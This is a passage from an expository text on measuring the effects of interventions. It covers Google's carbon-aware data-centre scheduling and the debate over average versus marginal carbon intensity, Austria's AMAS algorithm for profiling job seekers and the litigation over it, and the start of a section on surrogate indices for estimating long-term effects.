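4. An optimisation program sets a limit on each cluster's computing for every hour of the next day. The limits are usually lower when carbon intensity is high.
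5. During the day, Google's ordinary scheduling software starts jobs until it reaches the hourly limit. Any further flexible jobs wait in a queue.

For a single cluster, the program in step 4 minimises roughly

$$\lambda_e \sum_{h=1}^{24} \eta_h P_h + \lambda_p P_{\max}.$$

Here $\eta_h$ is the forecast carbon intensity in hour $h$, $P_h$ is the cluster's power use and $P_{\max}$ is its highest power use that day. The weights $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_p$ put a price on carbon and on peak power. Without the peak-power term, the program might schedule so much work in the cleanest hours that Google would need more machines. *Carbon Explorer* (2022), a model for designing data centres, also allows for such extra servers, and manufacturing them causes additional emissions.

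The program must leave enough capacity for the whole day's work. If demand comes close to the limit two days in a row, Google stops shifting work in that cluster for a week.

Google tested the system for two months from February 2021 by randomly choosing each day which clusters it would schedule. At the campus for which the researchers show results, the scheduled clusters used 1–2% less power in the hours with the highest carbon intensity. The effect varied a lot between clusters. On one day, two clusters reduced their power by about 8%, one for six hours and the other for three, while a third cluster had too little flexible work to make a difference.

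Radovanović and colleagues give no figure for any reduction in emissions. They warn that multiplying the change in power by the carbon intensity "does not necessarily yield the correct result". Randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because both groups of clusters draw on the same grid. Google can meter each group's power use, but comparing the groups can't show how the power plants responded.

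Google has since started to move work between places as well as hours, beginning with media processing for services such as YouTube and Photos, as it announced in *We now do more computing where there’s cleaner energy*.

### Average and marginal intensity

When a data centre uses one more megawatt-hour (MWh), most power plants carry on as before. One or a few plants raise their output, and their emissions per extra unit are the marginal carbon intensity. It can differ greatly from the average. Here is an invented example, in kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh:

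| | Early evening | Windy night |
|---|---|---|
| Average intensity | 400 | 120 |
| Marginal intensity | 450 | 900 |

At night, wind farms supply most of the electricity, which keeps average emissions per kilowatt-hour low. But they are already producing all they can, so a coal plant has to meet any extra demand. In the evening, a gas plant meets it.

Suppose a scheduler moves 1 MWh of work from the evening, when the grid's average emissions are 400 kg per MWh, to the night, when they are 120 kg. If the company reports emissions by hourly averages, its figure falls by 280 kg. But a gas plant generates 1 MWh less in the evening, which saves 450 kg, and a coal plant generates 1 MWh more at night, which adds 900 kg, so actual emissions rise by 450 kg. As in Goodhart's law, the scheduler has improved a proxy, the reported figure, at the expense of the goal of lowering emissions.

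If the grid can't carry all the wind power from a region, operators order wind farms to reduce their output, which is known as curtailment. Extra demand nearby can then use power that would have gone to waste, even if the average carbon intensity of the whole grid is high.

The choice of signal also greatly affects estimates of a job's emissions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows*, West, Moawad and colleagues (2025) calculated the emissions of seven large data analyses using both average and marginal signals. One genetics analysis used 21 kWh, which comes to 4.3 kg of carbon dioxide by the average estimate and 15.0 kg by the marginal one. They also found that shifting such work in time could cut its emissions by more than 80%, but this upper bound assumes perfect forecasts and unlimited machines.

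### Testing the signals on simulated grids

Researchers cannot run the same day on a real grid both with and without a shift, so they simulate the electricity market. The market uses the cheapest combination of power plants that meets demand without overloading any line.

Lindberg, Abdennadher and colleagues (2021), in *A Guide to Reducing Carbon Emissions through Data Center Geographical Load Shifting*, used a standard test grid with 73 nodes and 158 generators. They added four 250-megawatt (MW) data centres, each able to shift up to 20% of its demand to another location. In each step, the market determined which power plants ran, the data centres moved work according to one of four signals, and the market then determined the plants again. The table gives the change in the grid's emissions over a simulated year.

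| Signal | Predicted change | Change after the market responded |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal intensity at each location | −2.45% | −1.44% |
| Price at each location | −1.12% | −0.68% |
| Average intensity of each region | −1.42% | −0.68% |
| Unused low-carbon capacity in each region | −0.27% | +0.14% |

Marginal intensity worked best, but every prediction was too optimistic. A marginal rate describes the effect of a small change, and a shift of 50 MW can be large enough to make a different plant respond. The last signal raised emissions, because overloaded lines can prevent a data centre from receiving the spare clean power in its own region. The percentages would be smaller on most real grids, since these four data centres used almost a fifth of all the electricity.

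The average signal did reasonably well in that test, but *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (Jiang, Huber and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is unreliable even if users know it exactly and in time. Their model solves for prices, demand and average intensity together, so nobody acts on outdated figures. Customers in the model value each tonne of carbon at $20 and use less electricity when average intensity is high.

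An example with three generators shows how a signal based on average emissions can cut demand most where the cuts save least. If the cheapest plant is the dirtiest, average emissions are 0.91 tonnes per MWh once customers have responded, and demand falls by a third, from 48 to 32 MW. But these cuts reduce output from the most expensive plants, which are cleaner, so each MWh avoided saves only about half a tonne. If the cheapest plant is the cleanest, average emissions are 0.4 tonnes per MWh and demand falls by less than 3%, although each MWh avoided would save a full tonne.

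This didn't make the average harmful in their larger test on the 73-node grid. With carbon valued at $80 to $100 per tonne, customers used 4.6% less electricity and emissions fell by 10.7%. But these customers could only reduce their demand. A data centre that delays work has to use the electricity later, which can increase emissions.

*Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers* (Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic study so far. Its authors include Radovanović, and most of them work at Google. The study added a 400 MW data centre to a close replica of the Texas electricity market, which had almost 8,900 nodes and was adjusted to match how the market ran in 2023. Each day, the data centre ran at 480 MW during the nine hours a signal ranked best, 320 MW during the nine it ranked worst, and 400 MW during the other six. It was placed at either a northern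 site, where Google has a data centre and the region has a lot of wind power, or an eastern site in a region that depends on coal and gas.

| Signal | Saved per year, northern site (thousand tonnes of CO₂) | Saved per year, eastern site |
|---|---|---|
| Average intensity of the grid | 10.9 | −8.8 |
| Marginal intensity, estimated by WattTime | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| Local wind and solar output | 17.8 | −4.3 |
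| Local price | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| A different signal on different days | 42.9 | 18.9 |
| Best possible schedule | 65.4 | 36.4 |

At the eastern site, Google's usual signal would have caused higher emissions than no scheduling. The study also tested a simple rule of running more work at night. This saved almost as much money as following the electricity price but increased emissions, because cheap coal plants supplied the extra power.

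In the most successful method, the signal depends on the day's lowest price. If that price is close to zero, the grid is probably curtailing wind power, so the data centre follows the price. On other days, price hardly distinguishes coal from gas, so the northern data centre follows local wind and solar output in the cooler months and WattTime's marginal estimate in summer. This saved two to three times as much as following the price all year. Work that could also move between the two sites saved even more.

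Chen and colleagues tuned this method on a single year of data from one grid, though they tested it on each day using a rule fitted to the other 364. They also shifted work at only one or two data centres. If many large users followed the same signal, they could use up the spare wind power, and a different plant would then meet the extra demand. Google would have to test for this before applying the method to a whole region.

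### The case against marginal intensity

Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, argue against scheduling work by marginal intensity, even if the emissions from a shift come from the marginal plant. Nobody can measure marginal intensity directly. Meters show what each plant produced, but not what it would have produced if a data centre had used less. Companies such as WattTime therefore estimate it with statistical models, and different models can give very different results. WattTime acknowledges that it is hard to tell which model is closest without a known right answer. Electricity Maps has stopped supporting marginal data for this reason. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since WattTime sells marginal estimates and Electricity Maps sells averages.

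A second objection is that a marginal intensity of zero doesn't show how much more clean power is available beyond the next megawatt-hour. A scheduler that moves too much work into that hour may cause a gas plant to start. Wiesner and Kao would rather have grid operators publish the amount of excess power.

They also describe a night when a coal plant that is slow to change its output produces more power than anyone needs. The usual marginal figure is high because the plant burns coal, yet using the excess power would add no emissions. This objection is weaker because marginal intensity means the emissions that extra demand causes, which are zero here. The example shows a fault in some estimates of marginal intensity rather than in the concept itself.

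The Texas results don't clearly support either side. At the northern site, WattTime's estimate did no better than the average, which supports Wiesner and Kao's doubts. At the eastern site, using the estimate at least avoided the harm caused by using the average. Chen and colleagues also calculated the true marginal intensity inside their simulator, and following it saved more than following the other single signals. But the calculation requires network details and generators' bids, which data centres don't have, and following it would have raised the northern site's electricity bill by 6%.

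The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiesner and Kao concede that average intensity hides how grids work, and they defend it only as a transparent basis for accounting. Lindberg and colleagues, who favour marginal intensity, accept that the data for it are mostly private and that it is valid only for small shifts. Both sides also look for hours when clean power would otherwise go to waste. Wiesner and Kao suggest very low local prices as a sign of such hours, and the Texas method relies on the same sign.

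### Which power plants get built

All these tests take the existing power plants as given. That is reasonable for tomorrow's schedule, but a data centre may run for decades, and over that time its demand can influence which plants companies build or close. The long-run marginal intensity includes these changes. It is the difference in emissions per unit of extra demand after the supply of power plants has had time to adjust.

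Suppose the data centre in the invented example moves 1 MWh from evening to night every day for years. The extra demand at night makes wind farms more profitable, so developers build more of them. After three years, an extra MWh at night adds only 150 kg, and one less in the evening saves 350 kg. The shift, which used to add 450 kg a day, now saves 200 kg a day. Making up for the first three years takes almost seven more. An evaluator would therefore judge the shift a failure after five years but a success after twenty.

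Shifting work to cleaner hours can also cause long-term harm. If the extra demand at night keeps an old coal plant in business, the harm continues for as long as the plant stays open.

Chen and colleagues cite long-term models in which short-run marginal rates led to worse decisions over several years than either long-run rates or averages, because short-run rates don't account for new renewable plants. In their own simulation, scheduling by the average reduced revenue by 0.6% for coal plants and 0.4% for gas plants, and increased it by 0.6% for wind farms and 1.8% for solar farms, which might begin to shift investment. The average may therefore be a better guide to investment than to the next day's emissions. Higher revenue doesn't guarantee new solar farms, though, and the researchers stress that flexible demand alone won't close fossil-fuel plants.

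Long-run rates are even harder to check than short-run ones because they depend on forecasts of fuel prices, planning permission and energy policy. For example, if a law already fixes how much renewable power a state must build, a data centre's extra demand may have much less effect than a model that omits the law predicts.

### New rules for purchased electricity

Companies choose signals partly based on how they have to report emissions. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of accounting standards that private organisations maintain and many regulators refer to. Under its 2015 guidance, companies report emissions from purchased electricity, known as Scope 2, in two ways. The location-based figure multiplies electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based figure also accounts for contracts and certificates for clean power.

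A company can currently match its renewable energy certificates to its electricity use over a whole year. Certificates for solar power generated in June can therefore count towards computing on a December night, and a company can report "100% renewable" electricity while its data centre runs on gas for part of every day.

The GHG Protocol has proposed that certificates count only if the power is generated in the same hour as the company uses it and on a grid that could deliver it. Its overview of the proposals describes measures to make this easier, including estimated hourly profiles for companies without detailed meters, exemptions for smaller organisations, protection for existing contracts and a phase-in over several years.

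The public consultation opened on 20 October 2025, as the law firm Linklaters reported, and ran until 31 January 2026. It drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *GHG Protocol uppdaterar planen för nya klimatredovisningsstandarder*. Most supported more accurate reporting but disagreed on how companies should report renewable purchases. *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026), by the certificate trader STX Group, describes a split over how corporate purchases are supposed to clean up the grid. Supporters of strict matching expect it to direct money to new clean plants where and when the grid needs them. Critics worry about the cost and about regions without hourly data.

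The old rules are still in force in late 2026. The GHG Protocol had planned to publish the new ones in 2027. In July 2026 it announced that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards*, consultation on the complete draft is now planned for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the last quarter of 2028.

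Some companies will have to act sooner. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate targets, will require large electricity users to disclose how well their clean power matches their use hour by hour. In *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*, Google reported in November 2026 that trading in hourly certificates in the US mid-Atlantic region had increased by 437% in a year, with higher prices in the evening. Google argues that such prices encourage companies to build storage and clean plants for those hours. This is plausible, but Google is a major buyer and the market started from almost nothing.

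Hourly matching would improve the records, but they still wouldn't measure how a scheduler affects emissions. A company could schedule its work to match its own certificates closely and still cause a coal plant to generate more power. Chen and colleagues warn that judging flexible data centres by average emissions rates can reward them for increasing emissions, and they want the rules to account for local prices and overloaded power lines.

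The GHG Protocol is considering a model in which companies would publish separate statements on their physical emissions, their certificates and contracts, and how their actions changed emissions compared with what would otherwise have happened. A scheduler's results would belong in the third statement. Because that statement would depend on marginal estimates, auditors would face the problem that Wiesner and Kao describe.

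### Emissions per task and in total

Even a perfect signal would only reduce the emissions from a given amount of computing, and the amount of computing is growing quickly. Google's 2025 environmental report shows that emissions from its data centres' energy fell 12% in 2024, although they used 27% more electricity than in 2023. The 12% figure is market-based, so it reflects the clean power Google bought. Google's total emissions, on the measure it uses for its climate target, which includes suppliers, rose 11% in 2024, to 51% above 2019. Microsoft reported for the same year that its emissions were 23% higher than in 2020 and its energy use 168% higher.

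In August 2025, Google announced that the energy used for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year. A company's total energy use can still rise if it serves far more requests.

The rebound effect may connect the two. When a machine needs less energy for a task, the task becomes cheaper, people do more of it, and part of the saving disappears. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total energy use rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

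Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Efficiency kept up with demand in those years, so a rebound that cancels all savings isn't inevitable. After 2018, efficiency no longer kept up with demand. Data centres' share of US electricity rose from about 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, and the forecasts that Chen and colleagues cite put it between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

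Efficiency didn't necessarily cause this growth. Google reports that its data centres do six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, and their electricity use roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024, so they did about twelve times as much computing. Efficiency increased Google's electricity use only if the company's computing would have less than doubled without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Cheaper computing surely made some new services possible, but companies also invested heavily in AI because the models became more useful, and they might have paid for much of that computing at a higher price.

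Scheduling could have a small rebound effect, because lower electricity bills make expansion a little more attractive. In the Texas simulation, following the price cut the northern data centre's electricity bill by 13%, and following the average cut it by 11%. The rebound is probably weak for AI, where chips cost far more than the electricity to run them.

Ordinary growth in electricity use affects emissions much more than shifting work does. The best practical method in Texas cut the northern data centre's location-based emissions by about 3.8%. If the centre's electricity use grew by 27% a year, the rate Google reported for 2024, two months of growth would cancel that saving.

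Google's scheduler can't cut emissions by doing less work, because it must complete the day's computing and treats carbon only as a weighted factor in its objective. Under a cap on total emissions, staying below the cap would be the requirement, and somebody at Google would have to decide which work not to do.

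## The Austrian algorithm that sorted job seekers by their prospects

Public employment services rarely have enough money to train everyone who might benefit, so they have to choose whom to train. In 2015 Austria's service, the AMS, began looking for a new way to choose. Unemployment had risen sharply after the financial crisis, long-term unemployment stayed high even when the economy recovered, and AMS managers felt that their programmes achieved too little for their cost. They commissioned a statistical system to predict each unemployed person's chances of finding work and to guide decisions about support. It became known as AMAS, from the German for "labour market chances assistance system".

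After a trial and several delays, the AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. AMAS is much simpler than a program that learns fishing quotas, because it only compares each person with similar people from the past. But its targets are public, and economists have tested the plan behind it.

### How AMAS predicted a person's chances

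*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the technical documentation, lists the model's inputs as gender, age group, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties (counted only for women), type of occupation and the state of the regional labour market. The model also uses the length of current unemployment and a four-year record of work, earlier unemployment and AMS programmes.

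From these inputs, AMAS estimates the chance of reaching each of two targets:

- **Short-term:** at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months.
- **Long-term:** at least 180 days of unsubsidised work within 24 months.

People with more than a 66% chance of reaching the short-term target go into the high group. People with less than a 25% chance of reaching the long-term target go into the low group, and everyone else goes into the middle group.

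Holl and colleagues illustrate the method with a logistic regression, a formula that adds up a score $z$ from a person's characteristics and converts it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Their example is a prediction of the short-term target, made at the start of unemployment. It begins with an Austrian man under 30 who has at most compulsory schooling, worked steadily in a service job and lives in a favourable region. His score is 0.10, which means a 52% chance of meeting the target. The table shows what happens if one characteristic changes.

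| Change | Effect on the score | Chance of reaching the short-term target |
|---|---|---|
| Has completed an apprenticeship | +0.28 | 59% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 51% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Has a health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |

The working system looked up past job seekers with the same combination of characteristics instead of using this formula, according to *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Austrian Institute of Economic Research. If 25 out of 50 had reached the target, it gave a new person with that combination a 50% chance. Of the 81,000 possible combinations, about 49,000 had no past cases. When a combination had fewer than ten cases, the developers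 dropped characteristics until the group was large enough.

A few fixed rules overrode the prediction. Anyone who had been promised a job went into the high group. Because Austria guarantees young people training, everyone under 18 went into the middle group, as did people aged 18 to 24 whose prediction would have put them in the low group.

### Most support for the middle group

The AMS planned to leave people in the high group to find work largely on their own. The middle group would get the most contact with advisers and most of the expensive support, which includes training, help with course fees, hiring subsidies for employers, and temporary jobs in social enterprises and non-profit projects. In 2020 the cost of this support ranged from about €1,100 per person for course fees to €9,200 for a job in a non-profit project. The low group would mainly get cheaper counselling from outside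 organisations.

Unlike Austria, most countries that profile job seekers use the results to help people with poor prospects sooner. Bachberger-Strolz (2020), in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, criticises the Austrian debate for ignoring this alternative.

The Austrian plan used the long-term target only to identify the low group, who would lose access to most of the expensive programmes. The target is also undemanding. Someone who works for 180 days and is unemployed for the other 540 counts as a success, just like someone who works throughout. Neither target includes pay or job security.

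The AMS reasoned that people in the high group would find work anyway, and that the expensive programmes did too little for people in the low group. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is about the programmes' effects, which AMAS doesn't predict.

### Finding work and gaining from help

An employment service could try to measure at least three things about job seekers: their chance of finding work, how much they would benefit from support, and their lasting inclusion in society. AMAS estimates the chance of finding work. An invented example shows how much this can differ from the benefit of support. The percentages are chances of reaching the long-term target.

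| Job seeker | Group | Without a programme | With a programme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | High | 85% | 87% | 2 points |
| Bernd | Middle | 55% | 58% | 3 points |
| Clara | Middle | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| David | Low | 15% | 35% | 20 points |

Suppose the service can afford a programme for half of its clients, and has 100 clients like each of these four people. If it follows the Austrian plan and chooses those like Bernd and Clara, 18 more people reach the target. If it chooses those like Clara and David, 35 more do. If it chooses those like Anna and Bernd, who have the best chances, only five more do.

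The service needs to know how much the programme would raise each person's chance of finding work, and it can't tell that from the chance alone. Helping those with the worst chances works here because David gains a lot, but if the programme raised his chance by only one percentage point, almost anyone else would benefit more from his place.

Success rates after a programme can also mislead, because they include people who would have succeeded without it. Of every 100 people like Bernd, 58 reach the target after the programme, but 55 would have done so anyway. Among people like David, 35 of every 100 reach it, so the programme looks more successful for people like Bernd. Eppel and colleagues suspect that the AMS underrated its programmes for the low group because it looked at such raw rates.

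Lasting inclusion is harder to define. It might mean a secure job after five years, enough income to pay the rent, or better health and regular contact with other people. A programme could improve some of these without producing 180 days of unsubsidised work. For example, a temporary job in a social enterprise may give someone a routine and colleagues, but days worked there don't count towards either target. AMAS therefore omits the goal of inclusion and uses the chance of finding work as a proxy for the benefit from support.

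### Would the plan have helped more people?

The Austrian social affairs ministry (BMASGK) promised in its 2019 leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* that a recognised research institute would observe the introduction of AMAS so that officials could fix problems quickly. But according to Eppel and colleagues, nobody had tested whether the system was suited to directing support more effectively until they did in 2022.

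The researchers studied people who took part in AMS programmes between 2014 and 2017, before the new strategy, and worked out roughly which group AMAS would have put them in. They then compared each participant's employment, for up to five years afterwards, with that of similar unemployed people who had not taken part. The difference is an estimate of the programme's effect.

All four types of support increased employment on average. The table shows which group gained more, first in percentage points or days of work and then relative to how much its members would have worked without support.

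| Type of support | Larger absolute gain | Larger relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring subsidies | Low group | Low group |
| Temporary jobs in social enterprises and non-profit projects | Low group | Low group |
| Training by outside providers | Middle group | Low group |
| Help with course fees | About equal | Low group |

Eppel and colleagues conclude that concentrating this support on the middle group would probably not have made it more effective or efficient. The case for the AMS plan is strongest for training, where moving places to the middle group might put somewhat more people into work. For hiring subsidies and temporary jobs, the results support moving money away from the middle group. The gains also varied widely within each of the three groups, so the groups were too coarse for deciding who should get a programme.

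The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, which both represent employees, paid for the study. The comparison also relies on recorded characteristics. If the people who joined the programmes were more motivated, their motivation may explain part of the apparent gain. But this would distort the comparison between the groups only if it affected one group more than the other.

Bachberger-Strolz describes similar findings from earlier studies of a US scheme that sent people with long predicted unemployment to compulsory job services. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the predicted length of unemployment and the gain from the services. The AMS could have known before it built AMAS that such predictions may be a poor guide to who benefits.

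The published formula gives job seekers lower scores if they have had training or a subsidised job, although Eppel and colleagues found that both types of support help. A job seeker loses 0.21 for training in the previous four years and 0.43 for a subsidised job. This is probably because the AMS offers programmes to people who already have trouble finding work. The numbers may be good for predicting who will find a job, but they don't measure the effect of a course, so they can't be used to decide whether to offer someone one.

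### Errors among young people in Vienna

The plan also depended on putting people in the right group. Holl and colleagues report that, in about 440,000 cases with complete records, predictions at the start of unemployment were correct for 80% of cases in the high group and 85% in the low group. The high group made up 32% of all these cases, so in roughly 28,000 of them someone AMAS rated highly didn't find even 90 days of work. These people would have been offered little help. The documentation gives no accuracy figure for the middle group, which made up almost two thirds of the cases.

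*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of the model that focused on fairness, using data on young job seekers in Vienna. The researchers found that AMAS would have put more than 30% of these job seekers in the wrong group, which they consider too inaccurate for practical use. The result may not apply to older people, because young people have had little time to build an employment history, which the AMS, in a letter about the model, called the strongest input.

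The study also found that AMAS was biased by gender. It tended to put women in the high group by mistake, where they would have missed out on support. Critics had objected that the published formula lowers women's scores, but whether a lower score harms someone depends on how the AMS uses it. A woman who drops from the high group to the middle gains access to programmes, while one who drops from the middle to the low group loses it. In the complete records, 39% of men and 21% of women started in the high group, and 3% of men and 5% of women in the low group.

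Critics also objected to the use of citizenship, but its direct effect in the published formula is small, and citizens of other EU countries score higher than Austrians. Missing records may matter more. Recent immigrants don't have four years of Austrian insurance data, so AMAS assesses them with separate models that leave out how much they worked before. An experienced engineer and someone who has never had a job could look alike if both have just arrived with the same level of education.

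Achterhold and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the bias. Most made the model fairer without making it less accurate, so the AMS could probably have avoided much of the gender bias through better design. But a fairer version would still have predicted the chance of finding work, so it would have had the same main weakness.

### How past disadvantage carries over

AMAS learns from what happened to earlier job seekers, including any unfair treatment. If employers reject older applicants because of their age, fewer older people find work, and the model correctly predicts that later older applicants will struggle too.

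Removing age or gender from the inputs would solve only part of the problem, because disadvantage also shows up in people's work records. If employers' prejudice had once kept the young man with a 52% chance out of work for 15 months, so that he worked less than 75% of the past four years, his chance would fall to 31%. In the published formula, one earlier spell of unemployment adds 0.65, its length subtracts 0.80, and the lack of work subtracts 0.74. The record doesn't show why he was out of work, so AMAS treats him like anyone else with the same history.

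(An earlier spell probably raises the score because many Austrians do seasonal work, and their employers take them back every year.)

The prediction can then prolong the disadvantage by affecting who gets help. Suppose half of the people like David in the invented example got a programme in the past. Of those who did, 35% reached the long-term target, compared with 15% of those who did not. The average is 25%, just enough for the middle group. A budget cut then reduces the share with a programme to 40%. The average falls to 23%, and AMAS puts the next people like David in the low group. If they then get no programme, only 15% will reach the target.

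A prediction that people like David will miss the target was right for 77% of them after the budget cut and is right for 85% once they get no help. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the system had improved, although fewer people had found work.

Time spent unemployed works in a similar way. In the complete records, 4% of cases were in the low group at the start of unemployment, 45% after a year and 65% after two years. If advisers had followed the groups, someone who narrowly missed out on a programme at first would therefore have become less and less likely to be offered one later. Because the ban came before the national launch, nobody knows how strong these effects would have been.

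### Scarce money, consistency and advisers

*Information That Matters* (2024) reports that the AMS publicly gave three aims for AMAS: more efficient counselling, more effective support, and consistent decisions in place of arbitrary ones. These aims are reasonable. There isn't enough money to support everyone, so any method of choosing leaves some people out. Other countries' experience also suggests that profiling can help avoid spending money on people who would have found a job anyway.

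Consistency is also a serious argument for the algorithm, since two advisers may judge the same person differently. An adviser's prejudices are harder to detect than a number in a formula. People could object to the lower score for women because the developers had published it. But Holl and colleagues published only one equation in full, while the system used 96 models. Bachberger-Strolz complains that the public documentation of the method is too thin.

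The planned change was also smaller than it sounds, because people in certain priority groups could still get programmes however AMAS classified them. Bachberger-Strolz therefore expected very little to change in practice, and asked why the AMS was making such an effort.

The main safeguard was the adviser. The AMS described the prediction as a "second opinion" that advisers could overrule by moving a person up or down a group. They had to discuss the prediction with the job seeker and record any disagreement. Their role matters because they can ask about motivation, addiction, debt and housing, which AMAS did not take into account, as the judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court notes (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

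Training slides by the AMS (2020) show limits to this freedom. Advisers did not make the final decision when a classification came from a fixed rule, or when a further step, the "perspective check", reached a different result. *Information That Matters* also cites warnings that advisers might rely too heavily on the prediction and hadn't had enough training in overruling it. An adviser with ten minutes for each client may well accept the percentage on the screen.

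Even a careful adviser could correct only part of the problem. An adviser who knows that David has just paid off his debts can raise his estimated chance of finding work. But to decide whether he should get a training place, the adviser also needs an estimate of how much training would help him, which AMAS didn't provide.

### Five years of litigation over data protection

The data protection authority's ban, dated 16 August 2020, was to take effect in January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that no law authorised this kind of profiling clearly enough, and that it breached Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. The AMS's internal rules left the final decision to advisers, but the authority considered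 those rules non-binding and thought some decisions might rest on the prediction alone.

The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December 2020. It found that existing employment law allowed the AMS to use the data, and that AMAS only informed advisers' decisions. The authority had warned that shorter appointments would lead advisers to routinely adopt the predictions. The court replied that the case did not cover whether the AMS prevented such misuse.

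On 21 December 2023, the Supreme Administrative Court set this judgment aside. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that the court agreed the AMS could lawfully process the data, but took a stricter view of Article 22. It relied on a ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that the EU's highest court had issued two weeks earlier. Under that ruling, a score can itself be an automated decision if it strongly influences the person who receives it. Telling advisers to question the prediction was therefore not enough on its own to take AMAS outside Article 22. If AMAS fell under that article, it needed a specific law with safeguards, and Austria had no such law.

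The case went back to the Federal Administrative Court, which ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full power to decide and could use additional information to overrule AMAS, so its use was not a prohibited automated decision. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

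The courts examined who may process which data, under what law, and how much a person has to be involved in the decision. They did not have to decide whether 180 days of work in two years is a good measure of success, or whether the middle group gains most from support. Austrian employment law does contain a long-term goal. It requires the AMS to match workers and jobs as completely, economically and sustainably as possible, and to offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court cited these duties to show that the AMS was acting in the public interest, but it didn't test AMAS against them. The 2025 ruling is therefore compatible with the findings of Eppel and colleagues, because a system can comply with data protection law and still direct support to the wrong people.

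The ban also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020, before it won its case, the AMS deleted everything it had developed for AMAS, at a loss of about €2.5 million. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* quotes the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, as saying that the ruling confirmed the AMS had acted legally. He also said the AMS would not revive AMAS, because too much time had passed and "today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations".

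A more powerful model might put fewer people in the wrong group, but if the AMS trained it to predict the same two targets, it would still not show who gains from a programme. To find that out, the service would need to compare similar people with and without each type of support, and follow them long enough to see whether the gains last. In 2022, Eppel and colleagues could report on five years of employment only because their participants had started by 2017, and few governments want to wait that long before deciding which job programmes to keep.

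## Estimating long-term effects from early results

If an employment service ran a nine-year trial to measure a programme's effects on people, the labour market would have changed by the end, and probably the programme too. Evaluators therefore often rely on a surrogate, an early outcome used to estimate a later one not yet observed. Doctors use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and schools use test scores as a surrogate for earnings. Even the "long-term" target in AMAS covered only two years.

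A single early outcome can easily mislead. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome, and when researchers can use that prediction instead of waiting to measure it.

### The formula and its assumptions

The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from a trial in which some people receive a treatment and others don't. It includes early outcomes for both groups, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. The second consists of older records that contain both early and late outcomes but needn't show who received the treatment.

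1. In the older records, researchers fit a formula that predicts the late outcome $Y$ from the early outcomes $S$ and background characteristics $X$, such as age and education.
2. They apply this formula to everyone in the trial. Each person's predicted late outcome, $\hat{Y}$, is that person's surrogate index.
3. They subtract the average index of the untreated people from that of the treated people.

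In a randomised trial, the estimated long-term effect is therefore

$$\hat{\tau} = \text{average } \hat{Y} \text{ of the treated} - \text{average } \hat{Y} \text{ of the untreated}.$$

Suppose that in the older records each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. If a trial of smaller classes raises mathematics scores by three points and reading scores by two, the estimated effect on the chance of finishing school is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 percentage points.

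The estimate is right if three assumptions hold:

- Assignment to the treatment is fair, meaning that treated and untreated people with the same background differ only by chance. A lottery ensures this.
- No effect bypasses the surrogates. Once the early outcomes are known, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help to predict the late outcome.
- The link between early and late outcomes is stable, so that people with the same early outcomes and background do equally well later on, whether they are in the trial or in the older records.

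Smaller classes might break the second assumption by improving social skills that the tests don't measure. Using more early outcomes makes missing such an effect less likely, but Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't use the data to test the assumptions until the late outcome is observed.

### Nine years of employment in California

Their main test uses Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a lottery gave 4,405 people access to the programme and left 1,040 without its extra services. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties emphasised training more. Researchers later obtained employment records for the following 36 quarters.

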